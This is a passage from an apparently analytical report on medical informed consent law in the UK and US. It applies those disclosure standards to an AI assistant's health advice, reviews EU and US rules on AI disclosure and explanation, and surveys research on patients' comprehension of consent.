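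A doctor cannot satisfy *Montgomery* just by giving the patient more information. In paragraph 90 of the judgment, the court describes the doctor's role as a dialogue. It says that a doctor does not fulfil the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" she cannot be expected to grasp, or by routinely asking for a signature on a consent form.

To win damages, Montgomery also had to show that a warning would have changed what happened. Her obstetrician, McLellan, had already testified that Montgomery would "no doubt" have asked for a caesarean if warned. This was McLellan's reason for not warning her, and it became the best evidence that the risk was material and that the lack of a warning had led to the injury.

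The judges acknowledged that consultations are short, that doctors might practice more defensively and that court cases might become harder to predict. But they hoped that patients who knew the risks and took responsibility for their choices would be less likely to sue, and they thought that respect for patients' dignity required the change in any case.

### Which treatments a doctor may leave out

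In *Duce* (2018), the English Court of Appeal set out a two-stage test for applying *Montgomery*. At the first stage, medical experts help the court establish which risks the doctor knew or should have known about. At the second, the court itself decides whether those risks were material. Mrs Duce suffered permanent nerve pain after a hysterectomy in 2008. She lost at the first stage because gynecologists at the time did not know enough about this risk to have a duty to warn of it. The trial judge also found that she would have had the operation anyway.

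*Duce* was about risks and did not settle who decides which alternative treatments a doctor must mention. The UK Supreme Court considered that question in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). Neil McCulloch, aged 39, went into hospital twice with chest pains and died the day after his second discharge from pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. His cardiologist had not suggested anti-inflammatory drugs, because he was not in pain when she saw him and there was no clear diagnosis of pericarditis. His family argued that she should at least have discussed the drugs with him.

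The court ruled against the family and held that the professional standard determines which alternatives are reasonable. It gave the example of a condition with ten possible treatments, each of which some responsible doctors would consider. If the patient's doctor thinks only four are reasonable, and a responsible body of medical opinion supports her, she need not mention the other six. She must tell the patient about all four, not only the one she prefers, and about having no treatment if that is reasonable. She must also explain the advantages, disadvantages and material risks of each option.

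The family's lawyers had proposed a different way to divide the two stages. Medical experts would say which treatments exist, but the court would decide which were reasonable enough to mention, partly by considering what the patient would find significant. The judges called this argument "beguiling but flawed". They said that telling reasonable treatments from merely possible ones takes clinical skill, just as identifying risks does. A court-set test would make doctors describe treatments they thought unsuitable, and might overwhelm patients with options. Doctors would also have to guess what a judge might say years later, so cautious ones would list everything.

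The judges also rejected a compromise that would have required the doctor to mention any of the six treatments she had ruled out if she knew that other responsible doctors would offer it.

Many legal scholars dislike this result. Stanley and Forsberg (2024), in *Disappointingly clinical*, argue that it is inconsistent with *Montgomery* and splits the duty to disclose artificially. Mulheron quotes other critics who say that it brings the *Bolam* test back "by the back door", but disagrees with them because a judge cannot tell without medical evidence whether a treatment is hopeless or dangerous, and patients have never had a right to demand treatment that their doctor reasonably considers unsuitable. Judges can also reject expert evidence that is illogical, and since *McCulloch* several patients have shown that doctors wrongly failed to offer them reasonable options.

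Mulheron's argument works well for a treatment that would not help or would probably cause harm, but less well when a doctor rules out an operation because the likely improvement does not seem worth the risk. That judgment depends partly on how much the improvement means to the patient. Lady Hale had made a similar point about caesareans. In *McCulloch*, the court noted that no responsible body of doctors had denied that a caesarean was a reasonable alternative for Montgomery. If one had, McLellan might have been entitled not to mention caesareans, though she would still have had to disclose the risk of shoulder dystocia.

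### The divided law in the United States

The shift from doctors' judgment to patients' judgment is incomplete even in Britain, and in the United States it has reached only about half the states. In 2002, according to Studdert and colleagues, 25 states and the District of Columbia used the patient standard, 23 states used the professional standard, and two mixed them. Some legislatures had written the professional standard into law, apparently to limit the number and cost of malpractice claims. Hall (2024), in *Informed Consent in the Restatement of Medical Malpractice*, still found an almost even split, with no clear trend either way.

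The American Law Institute, a private organization of legal experts, publishes summaries of American law called restatements, which influence courts but do not bind them. Its members approved the first restatement of medical malpractice on May 17, 2024, according to the Institute's *Torts* (2024). Hall, one of its three drafters, says the drafters first tried to blend the two standards, but that their advisers were dissatisfied with the result. The restatement now sets out each standard separately without choosing between them.

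The two standards overlap more than their names suggest. Under either, a doctor must explain the general nature and purpose of the treatment, answer relevant questions truthfully and pass on anything she knows the patient reasonably wants to hear. Under the restatement's professional standard, a doctor also cannot defend herself by citing a common practice that her colleagues consider unacceptable. Hall hopes the standards will converge, because medical schools now teach doctors to focus on what patients want to know. Both standards require doctors to make a reasonable effort to explain, and neither makes them liable merely because a patient failed to understand.

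Kohn, in *Informed Consent in the New Restatement on Medical Malpractice*, doubts that doctors have changed that much, pointing out that medical trainees still commonly practice pelvic exams on unconscious women who have not consented. Kohn, who advised on the restatement, also sees a slow movement toward the patient standard and fears that treating the two standards as equals will hold it back. The drafters' survey of the states' highest courts found an almost even split, and it is better evidence about the trend than Kohn's impression of a "creeping move". But Kohn's example is a good reason not to assume that professional opinion will come to match what patients want.

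On alternative treatments, the restatement is close to *McCulloch*. It suggests that courts may limit the duty to medically reasonable alternatives, even in states with the patient standard. For these, it requires less than the British court does, since a doctor need only say that an option exists and what it basically involves. A patient who wants to know its risks and benefits must ask.

American courts have also considered whether doctors must disclose facts about themselves that are unrelated to the treatment. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), California's supreme court held that a patient could sue a doctor who had concealed an economic interest in the procedures he performed. The restatement does not follow *Moore*. Its drafters do not treat failing to volunteer a financial conflict as a breach of informed consent, though they say the patient might have a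 claim for breach of the doctor's duty of loyalty. The doctor must still answer truthfully if the patient asks a relevant question. But few patients would think to ask whether their surgeon stands to profit from what happens after the operation, so this rule has the same weakness the UK Supreme Court found in the Scottish rulings against Montgomery.

### What the choice of standard changes

The choice of standard affects who wins in court. Studdert and colleagues collected 714 jury verdicts on informed consent from 25 states between 1985 and 2002. In 555 of them, the patient said a surgeon had failed to disclose a risk. Patients won 27% of these cases in states with the patient standard and 17% in states with the professional standard.

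To check whether juries in states with the patient standard were simply more sympathetic to patients, the researchers looked at malpractice verdicts from the same states that had nothing to do with consent. Patients won 36% of those cases in states with the patient standard and 37% in the others, so general sympathy is unlikely to explain the gap in consent verdicts. After the researchers adjusted for the severity of the injury, the size of the risk and several other factors, the odds of a patient winning a consent case were 2.15 times as high under the patient standard, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.32 to 3.50. Odds are wins divided by losses, so this does not mean that patients won more than twice as often. Before adjustment, they won 27% of consent cases under the patient standard and 17% under the other, or about 1.6 times as often.

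The size of the risk also mattered. Patients won 43% of cases in which the risk was about 1 in 10, but only 10% of those in which it was about 1 in 5,000.

Verdicts reveal little about ordinary conversations between doctors and patients. Only about 5–15% of malpractice claims end in a verdict, and people generally sue only after they have been hurt, so patients who weren't told about a risk but recovered well have no reason to sue. Cases that reach a jury often depend on conflicting memories of what the doctor said. The patient's odds of winning were 44% lower when the doctor insisted that he had given the warning, but the verdict doesn't show who remembered correctly.

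The few studies that looked at conversations found much less difference between the two standards. Hall cites research from the early 1980s that found few observable differences in how doctors talked to patients under each. Hall takes this as an early sign that the standards were converging, but doctors may also not have known or cared which one applied to them. British research suggests that ignorance of the law is at least part of the problem. *Examining the variation in consent in general surgery* cites several studies in which some surgeons had not heard of *Montgomery*, and others in which surgeons frequently left key information out of consent discussions. *Challenging the Comparison in Montgomery Between Patients and ‘Consumers Exercising Choices’* (Jackson, 2021) cites some evidence that discussions before treatment have become longer since the judgment, but doctors in many specialties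 told Britain's medical regulator that they did not have time to tailor them to each patient.

The judgment had a much clearer effect on legal claims. *The effect of the Montgomery judgment on settled claims* (Wald, Bestwick and Kelly, 2020) covers claims that Britain's National Health Service (NHS) settled between 2005 and 2019. The number of settled claims involving a failure to inform patients grew by about 10 a year before the judgment and about 40 a year after it. Growth in claims for other reasons barely changed, from 334 a year to 318.

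The sharpest change was in cases where failure to inform was added to a different main complaint. The annual increase in these cases rose from about 2 to 18. The researchers suspect that lawyers were using *Montgomery* to improve their chances in other negligence cases. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Sharp rise in NHS negligence claims for lack of informed consent*, the annual cost of all claims involving failure to inform rose from £28 million in 2015 to £62 million in 2019, though they made up only about 2,300 of the 70,000 claims studied. Wald says the Supreme Court expected litigation to decrease, but it increased.

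The judgment is the most likely cause of the increase, because other claims kept growing at their old rate. But the figures do not show that doctors were telling patients less, or that the extra claims were unjustified. Claims can take years to settle, and Mulheron notes that courts apply the *Montgomery* test to treatment as far back as the 1990s. So many of the claims settled by 2019 were probably about conversations that took place before the judgment. The court hoped that well-informed patients would sue less, and claims from patients who had not been well informed cannot show whether it was right.

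### The two stages applied to the heart tablet

None of these cases is about software, but they suggest how the patient standard could apply to AI. Under this reasonable-user standard, an assistant should disclose what a reasonable person in the user's position would find significant. The woman considering the heart tablet has asked for advice about one drug, so the assistant has to decide which other options to mention and what to tell her about each.

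At the first stage, the assistant could leave out options that no responsible doctor would suggest for her, such as a herbal remedy without good evidence or a drug that reacts dangerously with one she already takes. It should mention other reasonable treatments for someone with her level of risk, including changes to her diet or exercise, and the option of taking nothing. It can recommend the tablet as long as it does not present it as her only choice.

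An assistant should have less freedom to leave out options than *McCulloch* gives a cardiologist. A cardiologist can examine the woman and read her medical records, but an assistant may know only what she has typed. If it rules out a drug because it wrongly assumes that she has kidney disease, she may never find out that the drug was an option. It could reduce this problem by briefly saying what it has ruled out and why. The Supreme Court's concern about overwhelming patients also applies less here, because she can ask for a longer list and read it when she likes.

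The reason for leaving something out should also be medical. If the assistant did not mention exercise because its developer earned a commission on the tablet, the user would have the same kind of complaint as the patient in *Moore*, but she would generally lack the protection of a doctor's duty of loyalty.

At the second stage, what she should be told would depend on what a reasonable person in her position would want to know, not on what doctors or developers usually say. That would include the size of the benefit, the muscle pain and how the other options compare. If the developer found that people who read about the muscle pain often refused the tablet, and removed the warning to prevent heart attacks, it would be relying on McLellan's argument for not mentioning shoulder dystocia. That argument fails in both cases because a warning that changes people's decisions is material.

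The second part of the materiality test could require more of an assistant than of a doctor. If the woman has mentioned her sore joints, the assistant should realize that muscle pain may matter more to her than to most people. Some assistants can draw on months of earlier conversations, so they may have much more of this kind of information than a doctor does after a short appointment.

The cases offer less help with how to state the benefit. For Mulheron, how a doctor describes the size of a risk, such as with a percentage or the word "uncommon", is a clinical judgment that falls under the professional standard. Yet in *Montgomery* the Supreme Court said that the *Bolam* test does not cover the skill of explaining risks well. On Mulheron's view, a doctor who said only that the tablet cuts the risk by 25% could defend herself by showing that responsible colleagues do the same. The Supreme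 Court's view fits better with the purpose of the materiality test, since a patient who misreads the 25% cannot properly weigh the benefit against the muscle pain.

The AI system itself may also be wrong. Mulheron describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments and was trained on data from a single New York hospital. Cancer doctors in Taiwan noticed that its recommendations reflected American prescribing, whereas Taiwanese patients regularly receive lower doses to limit side effects. English courts have not yet decided whether a doctor must tell patients about such a risk. But a Taiwanese patient who knew that the system was trained on patients who usually took higher doses might well ask for a lower one.

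## Laws on AI disclosure and explanation

English judges have not yet decided what doctors must tell patients about AI, but several legislatures have made rules on disclosure. In the consent cases, judges chose whether the doctor's view or the patient's should determine what to disclose. Lawmakers can also specify the content of a disclosure in advance. Most AI disclosure laws do this, so a company can comply with one standard sentence. Fewer laws give people a right to an explanation of a decision about them, and these laws give more weight to the affected person's needs.

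### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

The broadest rule is Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It requires companies that supply chatbots or voice assistants to design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than their first interaction. The rule has applied since August 2, 2026, as Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues confirm in their medical and legal review, *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (2026). According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

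In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed large parts of the AI Act, which has caused some confusion about when Article 50(1) took effect. The regulation did not delay that article. It eased only one transparency duty, the requirement to mark AI-generated text, images and sound as artificial, by giving companies with systems already on the market until December 2, 2026 to comply. That deadline has also passed.

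Companies can leave out the notice if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they were dealing with an AI. This exception could cover most people who open a well-known chatbot app, although the website ComplianceHub calls it narrow. The *Montgomery* test also depends on a hypothetical reasonable person, but it adds to a doctor's duties by requiring them to disclose what a reasonable patient would find significant, while this exception removes a company's duty to disclose what a reasonable user would notice.

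Article 50(1) requires very little information. "You are chatting with an AI system" is enough. The woman asking about the heart tablet already knew that, and the article does not entitle her to be told about the 2.5 percentage points or the muscle pain. The notice is more useful to a patient who writes to "Anna" on a hospital website at night and thinks Anna is a nurse. If the patient knew that Anna was software, she might phone instead.

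### The right to an explanation of an automated decision

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The decision must be based solely on automated processing, but according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a 2023 ruling read that condition broadly enough to cover credit scores on which another company "draws strongly" when deciding whether to offer a contract.

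*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, is the leading case on what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her too great a risk in an automated assessment. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and gave her a score suggesting that her credit was very good.

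An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had produced with the same method over a 12-month period.

The GDPR lets people contest an automated decision and give their own view of it, which they can hardly do without understanding the reasons for it. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, therefore required a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data. Neither a complex formula by itself nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the system even if it is complex.

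The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. Suppose applicants needed 60 points, each year at the same address earned four points, and CK had 52. If the agency gave her only the formula, she would still have to find her own values and do the calculation. If it told her that two more years at her address would have been enough, she would know what counted against her. She could also spot a mistake if she had lived there for longer than the agency thought.

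This is close to a patient standard, since the explanation has to serve the person contesting the decision. But judges may not be good at telling which form of explanation serves that person best. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (Mansi, Karusala and Riedl, 2025) cites research in which explanations of what would have changed the result were not intuitive to judges.

The words "actually applied" also mean that the explanation must be faithful. "Equal weighting" was easy to understand, but it did not explain how CK had failed the check with an apparently good score. The expert's list would have helped CK check whether the agency's account was true, but a short explanation cannot do that. The judges gave part of this checking to data protection authorities and courts. If a company says that the information contains trade secrets, it must show the information to one of these bodies, which then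 decides how much the person may see. Austria could no longer apply a law that generally refused access whenever a trade secret was involved.

That protection is slow for a dispute over €10 a month. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favor in October 2019, more than five years before the Court of Justice gave its judgment.

### Article 86 and its uncertain start

A bank can often avoid the GDPR right by having an employee make the final decision. Article 86 of the AI Act partly closes this gap, because it also covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. Under the current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the affected person has a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organization using the system. These must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant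 effects and the person believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Her own view thus helps determine whether she has the right, but not what the explanation contains.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers only uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk in Annex III, such as hiring, education and emergency patient triage. Most AI-enabled medical devices fall under a different annex, so a patient would generally have no right under Article 86 to learn how software that read her scan influenced her diagnosis.

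It is also unclear when the right begins. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's Sozialministerium, gave the date as August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus did not postpone Article 86 itself, but it delayed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to December 2, 2027. Since Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, the more natural reading is that it covers almost nothing before then. A claimant could argue that it already applies to her bank's system because Annex III lists it, and the amended law does not clearly rule this out.

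Many people may have to wait past December 2027 for a right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act. The Act will cover high-risk systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could keep using an old, unchanged hiring system and perhaps never owe a rejected applicant an explanation.

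The European consumer organization BEUC wants authorities to interpret Article 86 in light of CK's case. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that an explanation should help people recognize a breach of the law and complain about it. It also proposes that companies explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and warns that without official guidelines the right could become "a purely formal obligation". BEUC is a lobbying group, but its worry is reasonable, because the phrase "the main elements of the decision" is vague enough that a company might try to satisfy it with a standard paragraph about income and payment history. Mansi and colleagues point out that AI companies have much stronger commercial reasons to make explanations useful to the professionals who use their systems than to help the people those professionals turn down.

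Neither right helps the woman with her original question, because an assistant that gives her advice isn't making a decision about her. If an insurer's system later refused to pay for the tablet, European law would entitle her to a much better explanation of the refusal than of the medical advice.

### Rules for health care

Italy has the simplest rule for patients. Article 7 of its Law 132/2025 requires that they be told whenever their care involves AI, according to Santangelo and colleagues, who would instead require more disclosure the more material the AI's role is to the patient. A program that sorts appointments may not matter to a pregnant woman, but one that estimates her risk during birth probably does. For the risk estimate, they would also tell her about the system's limits, the chance of error and how a human supervises it, and let her ask for an assessment without AI. Italy's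 rule is easier to apply, since a hospital only has to know whether it used AI. But a patient who is told only that AI was used in her care cannot tell which part of that care to ask about.

California's Assembly Bill 3030, which took effect in January 2025, covers messages about a patient's health that clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices produce with generative AI. Each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. Letters and emails must have the disclaimer at the beginning, and online chats must display it throughout. Messages about billing and appointments are exempt, as are messages that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed.

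A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 requires health care providers to disclose their use of AI in a patient's treatment, normally no later than the day the treatment starts. Utah's law, as amended in 2025, requires licensed professionals to disclose their use of generative AI in high-risk conversations, such as those giving personal medical advice. Other businesses in Utah must answer truthfully if a customer clearly asks whether she is talking to an AI, but they don't have to tell customers who don't suspect it and so don't ask.

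| Law | What the person should learn | Who settles the content | Is a fixed sentence enough? | Does a clinician's review remove the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | That she is dealing with an AI | Lawmakers | Yes | In effect, if the clinician sends the message |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Lawmakers in outline, authorities and judges in detail | No | No |
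| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | How the system used her data to reach the result | Judges, by what she needs to contest it | No | Often, since the decision is no longer solely automated |
| Italy, Law 132/2025 | That her care involves AI | Lawmakers | Probably | No |
| California, AB 3030 | That AI generated the message, and how to reach a human | Lawmakers | Yes | Yes |
| Texas | That her treatment involves AI | Lawmakers | Yes | No |
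| Utah | That she is dealing with an AI | Lawmakers | Yes | Mostly, since the law targets AI with little human oversight |

California's exemption gives clinics a reason to have someone read the messages, which may protect patients better than the disclaimer does. It also makes sense if the main concern is who takes responsibility. But a quick review can miss errors. Santangelo and colleagues describe a study in which radiologists read mammograms with AI support. When the AI suggested a wrong category, accuracy fell from about 80% to below 20% among inexperienced readers, and to 45.5% even among very experienced ones. Checking a message differs from reading an X-ray, but a tired doctor with 60 drafts to approve could easily make the same kind of mistake. The patient would receive a wrong message without being told that AI had written it.

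### What developers wrote when told to explain

A right to a clear explanation is of little use if nobody can write one. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2026) studied 194 students on a graduate course in software engineering and machine learning, most of whom had experience in data science or software. The students spent about eight hours explaining an imaginary device that photographs the eye and grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, from 0 to 4. They wrote one explanation of the device in general, such as a handbook for nurses, and one of an individual result, such as a handout for the patient.

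In the first experiment, 124 students received one of six versions of a policy. The short versions had one sentence from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, calling for plain language and clear explanations. The long versions added a list of requirements, including an eighth-grade reading level, a description of the system's limits and a way to report harm. The stated purpose was either to protect people's dignity or to help humans and AI work together, and some versions gave no purpose. Following the policy did not affect the students' grades. In the second experiment, another 70 students received the long policy, and their grades depended on following it.

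The researchers checked the explanations against nine of the policy's requirements and measured reading level with a standard formula. They also looked for four faults:

- Even an expert could not make sense of the explanation, or it was technically wrong.
- The reader needed to know about machine learning.
- A patient needed to know medical terms.
- The explanation described the model and ignored how people would use the device.

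Two raters who scored the same 40 explanations agreed almost perfectly. But no patients or nurses took part in the scoring, so the results depend on the researchers' view of what they would understand. The researchers had interviewed patients and clinicians beforehand, and accept that their own judgments may be harsher than those of ordinary users.

The policy's length made little difference in the first experiment, and the researchers detected no effect from its stated purpose. Grading improved compliance with most requirements, but even with grading, only 47% gave a way to report misuse or harm, and only 20% said which personal data the system had used. Only four patient explanations across both experiments were readable at an eighth-grade level. The researchers judged that 88% of patient explanations in the first experiment required knowledge of machine learning, and grading reduced this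 only to 86%.

Nearly every patient explanation in the first experiment included an eye image with highlighted areas, often with no explanation of the highlights. One student printed a list of numbers for the pixels in the top row of the image. A better handout named the disease, warned that it could cause severe vision loss and told the patient to see an eye specialist urgently. Clinicians the researchers consulted preferred even less detail than the best students gave.

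Grading did significantly reduce one fault, neglecting how people would use the device. To get the marks, students had to write something about possible harms and how to prevent them, which took their attention away from the model.

The policies helped so little mainly because they described a good explanation without showing how to produce one. Students used the software tools they already knew. Afterwards they complained about having to write plainly, but hardly any wondered what a patient would want to know. They had no access to clinicians and only a few hours of teaching on explanations, whereas makers of real medical devices can hire consultants and test their leaflets. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against heavily supervised regulation, but much stronger evidence against publishing a principle and expecting ordinary developers to apply it.

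Doctors also seem to find it hard to judge what patients want to know, since surgeons have left key information out of consent discussions. But a doctor can see when a patient looks puzzled, while a developer writes one text for thousands of people she will never meet. Medical schools also let students practice on actors who play patients. Nahar and colleagues recommend similar practice for developers, and suggest using language models to play users or criticize drafts. Such training would not have helped Nadine Montgomery, because her obstetrician already knew what she would want.

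### The case for fixed notices, and against them

The students' failures strengthen the case for fixed notices. If developers are poor judges of what patients need, a regulator can write the notice once and test it on patients first. Displaying it costs almost nothing, and an inspector can easily check that it is there. Standard wording also leaves companies less room to soften bad news. A notice may also cover much of what users want to know. Nahar and colleagues report that people tend not to ask for technical detail, but want to know that a model is in use, what data it relies on and whether outsiders have audited it.

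A fixed notice such as "AI can make mistakes" cannot be adapted to the person or the answer. If every letter from a Californian clinic carries the disclaimer, patients will probably stop noticing it. It is also unclear whether patients who do notice it will treat the advice differently, which is why researchers have tested an Article 50 label in an experiment.

A notice works best for facts that are the same for every user, such as who made the system, who has tested it and how to reach a human. But the tablet's benefit depends on the woman's own risk of a heart attack, so a legislature cannot write the explanation of that benefit in advance.

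## Surveys of what patients and AI users understand

Courts and legislatures mostly regulate what providers tell people, not what people understand. Medical researchers have studied understanding for decades, usually by giving people a questionnaire after they sign a consent form. Most of these studies concern clinical trials, but the smaller number on surgery give no reason to think that ordinary patients understand more than trial participants do.

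### Three reviews of patients' comprehension

In *Informed Consent: How Much and What Do Patients Understand?*, Falagas and colleagues (2009) reviewed 23 articles on consent to surgery and 30 on consent to research, all published from 1961 to 2006. Surgical patients showed adequate overall understanding in 6 of the 21 studies that measured it, and adequate understanding of the risks in 5 of 14. Research participants did somewhat better, with adequate understanding of the aim of the research in 14 of 26 studies and of the risks in 8 of 16.

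These figures are counts of studies, so 6 out of 21 does not mean that 29% of patients understood their operation. A study could still fall short of whatever level counted as adequate even if most of its patients understood. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) cites the review as showing that only 50% of participants properly understood every component of consent, which cannot be worked out from these counts.

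A much larger meta-analysis from 2015 did estimate the share of people who understood what they were consenting to. It pooled 103 studies of clinical trial participants, or of parents and guardians who had consented for them.

| What participants had to understand or do | Share who succeeded |
|---|---|
| Know that they could leave the trial at any time | 75.8% |
| Know that taking part was voluntary | 74.7% |
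| Understand the potential benefits | 74.0% |
| Understand the purpose of the trial | 69.6% |
| Understand the risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Name at least one risk | 54.9% |
| Understand what a placebo is | 53.3% |
| Understand randomization, meaning that chance decides who gets which treatment | 52.1% |

Understanding of these points had not measurably improved in 30 years. The researchers suggest that trials may have become harder to explain, or that nobody has tried hard enough to explain them. They also accept that their analysis may have lacked the statistical power to detect an improvement.

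The averages are a poor guide to how many people understood everything they needed to. If 75% of participants understood each of five facts, and understanding one didn't affect the chance of understanding another, only 24% would understand all five (0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24). In practice the share would probably be higher, because people who understand one fact are more likely to understand another. A summary of consent research, published by the American hospital system Temple Health, describes a 2006 study of 204 elderly patients, 40% of whom had low literacy. Only 28% answered every comprehension question correctly the first time, but 80% did after a second round of teaching.

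### Why the results range from 7% to over 90%

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska were stricter about which studies they accepted. They left out interviews and surveys that only asked people whether they felt informed, and required each study to make its questionnaire available. Of the 4,263 articles they found, 14 qualified. They report that only a small minority of patients understood placebos, randomization, risks and side effects.

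The review's own table does not support this for risks. Nine of the studies covered risks or side effects. In a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, only 7% of participants answered correctly about side effects, and in two American studies 20% and 30% understood the risks. But the figure was 79% among parents in a South African vaccine trial, 87–94% in a large trial in Botswana, and 83–100%, depending on the group, in an American HIV vaccine trial. Comprehension of risks varied so widely across these studies that an average would mean very little. The discussion also presents two figures as the review's own results: 69.6% for understanding a trial's purpose and 54.9% for naming a risk. Both match the 2015 meta-analysis exactly, and neither appears in the table.

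Some of the variation comes from the type of question. Three of the 14 studies used true-or-false items, including those in Botswana and the American HIV vaccine trial, which had some of the highest scores on risk. If a share *k* of participants knows the answer to a true-or-false item and everyone else guesses, half of the guessers will be right, so the share who answer correctly is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. A score of 87% would then mean that about 74% knew the answer. The 2015 meta-analysis also found that people did worse on several topics, including naming a risk, when they had to answer in their own words.

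Results also depend on what the question is about. The American study with the 20% result asked cancer patients whether they understood that the benefits were uncertain and that taking part carried additional risks. Understanding this is harder than recognizing a side effect on a list, and closer to what a person needs to know before agreeing.

The delay between consent and questioning makes a difference, though it does not explain the extremes. One Canadian study questioned people between two months and five years after consenting, and only 13–49% understood the placebo, depending on the trial. But researchers questioned the participants in Mali within two days and those in Botswana within 30 days.

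Nearly all of these questionnaires tested memory. The exception was an Italian study of 60 people with multiple sclerosis, who could look for the answers in the consent form, so it tested whether they could find and use the information. About 97% of those who found the relevant passage answered the question about benefits correctly, compared with about 35% of those who did not.

Neither is quite the same as understanding at the moment of choice. The woman considering the heart tablet might weigh the 2.5 percentage points, decide, and forget the number by the following month. Her decision would still have been informed. Another patient might repeat "2.5 percentage points" without any idea whether that is a lot. A low score long after consent is therefore weak evidence that the person did not understand when she signed, while a low score within an hour or two is much stronger evidence. Patients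 also need to remember some facts after they consent. A trial participant who has forgotten that she can leave cannot make use of that right, and the woman needs to remember the risk of muscle pain for as long as she takes the tablet.

### Feeling informed and being informed

Patients often overestimate how much they have understood. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's review includes an Argentine study of 105 people in rheumatology trials. In that study, 51.4% of participants rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% scored high when tested. Another 58.1% scored in the middle and 27.6% scored low. Most participants remembered reading the whole consent form.

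The earlier review by Falagas and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Participants were satisfied with the amount of information in 12 of 15 research studies, a much better result than on any measure of their understanding. The comparison is loose, because people can be satisfied with the amount of information without claiming to have understood it. But a hospital that relied on satisfaction surveys would probably conclude that its consent process worked well.

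Much of the law and philosophy of consent relies on patients being able to ask questions, and this gap weakens that safeguard. Patients who wrongly believe they have understood have no reason to ask. Others know they are confused but keep quiet, like the 10% of participants in the Canadian study who admitted they had been afraid to ask questions. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska suspect that doctors also overestimate their patients' understanding, partly because patients tell them that everything is clear.

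### Research mistaken for treatment

In a trial, chance may decide which treatment a patient gets, and the protocol may fix the dose, because the aim is to learn something that will help future patients. A participant with the therapeutic misconception may expect the real treatment instead of a placebo, and may also think that the researchers have chosen everything for her benefit, as her own doctor would.

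A patient can hold this belief while knowing that she is in a trial. In the American cancer study with the 20% result, every participant understood that it was research, and 90% knew they could leave. Yet patients did not realize that the treatment was experimental rather than standard care, and over 30% were unaware that alternatives existed. In the 2015 meta-analysis, 62.4% of participants had no therapeutic misconception, so more than a third did. The term there meant simply being unaware that success was uncertain, which is narrower than mistaking the purpose of the whole trial.

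The way patients enter a trial can encourage them to mistake it for medical care. *Consenting of the vulnerable*, a study of 35 people with advanced cancer in Mexico, found that 86% had been invited by the doctor already treating them. When asked why they had to sign the consent form, 46% said it was to receive free treatment. Only two of the 35 knew what the form said about risks and benefits. A patient could reasonably see an offer of free treatment from her own doctor as medical care.

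### Beliefs about cure

Patients receiving ordinary treatment can also misunderstand its purpose. In 2012, Weeks and colleagues published a survey of 1,193 American patients receiving chemotherapy for lung or colorectal cancer that had spread. Chemotherapy can prolong life and relieve symptoms in such cases, but it is very unlikely to cure the cancer. The answers of 69% of the patients with lung cancer and 81% of those with colorectal cancer did not show that they understood a cure was very unlikely. Patients who rated their doctor's communication most highly were more likely to be mistaken.

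Later studies elsewhere found similar beliefs. In Spain, 74% of patients with advanced cancer were wrong about whether treatment could cure them, according to *Clinicians’ and Advanced Cancer Patients’ Estimates of Treatment Efficacy and Toxicity*. In a smaller study, *Expectations and perception of cancer treatment goals in previously untreated patients*, 26 of 30 patients whose treatment was only palliative believed moderately or strongly that it would cure them. In *Expectations concerning cancer treatment*, 78% of patients with inoperable lung cancer put the chance of a cure above 50%, whereas 75% of oncologists' answers put it at 50% or lower.

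The wording affects these results as well. In *Patient expectations of benefit from systemic treatments for metastatic prostate cancer*, 59% of men correctly answered that treatment was "not at all likely" to cure them, 8% did not know, and 33% thought a cure at least a little likely. That 33% includes the 12% of all the men who chose only "a little likely", perhaps to leave room for hope. The Spanish study mentions denial as a common way of coping with advanced cancer, so a man may put his chance of a cure at 80% on a questionnaire and still make a will.

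However, some of these answers express belief, not just hope. Patients who know that their cancer is incurable are more likely to receive palliative care, so the belief seems to affect what people choose. A false belief about a cure is also more serious than most errors on a consent questionnaire, because many patients accept weeks of nausea mainly for the chance of a cure.

### What patients think the form is for

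Most patients interviewed for *The consent process* assumed that the main purpose of a treatment consent form was to stop them from taking legal action if something went wrong. One called it the hospital's "get out of jail free card". They were wrong about the law, since a signature does not excuse negligence, but the mistake could matter if an injured patient thinks she has signed away her right to complain.

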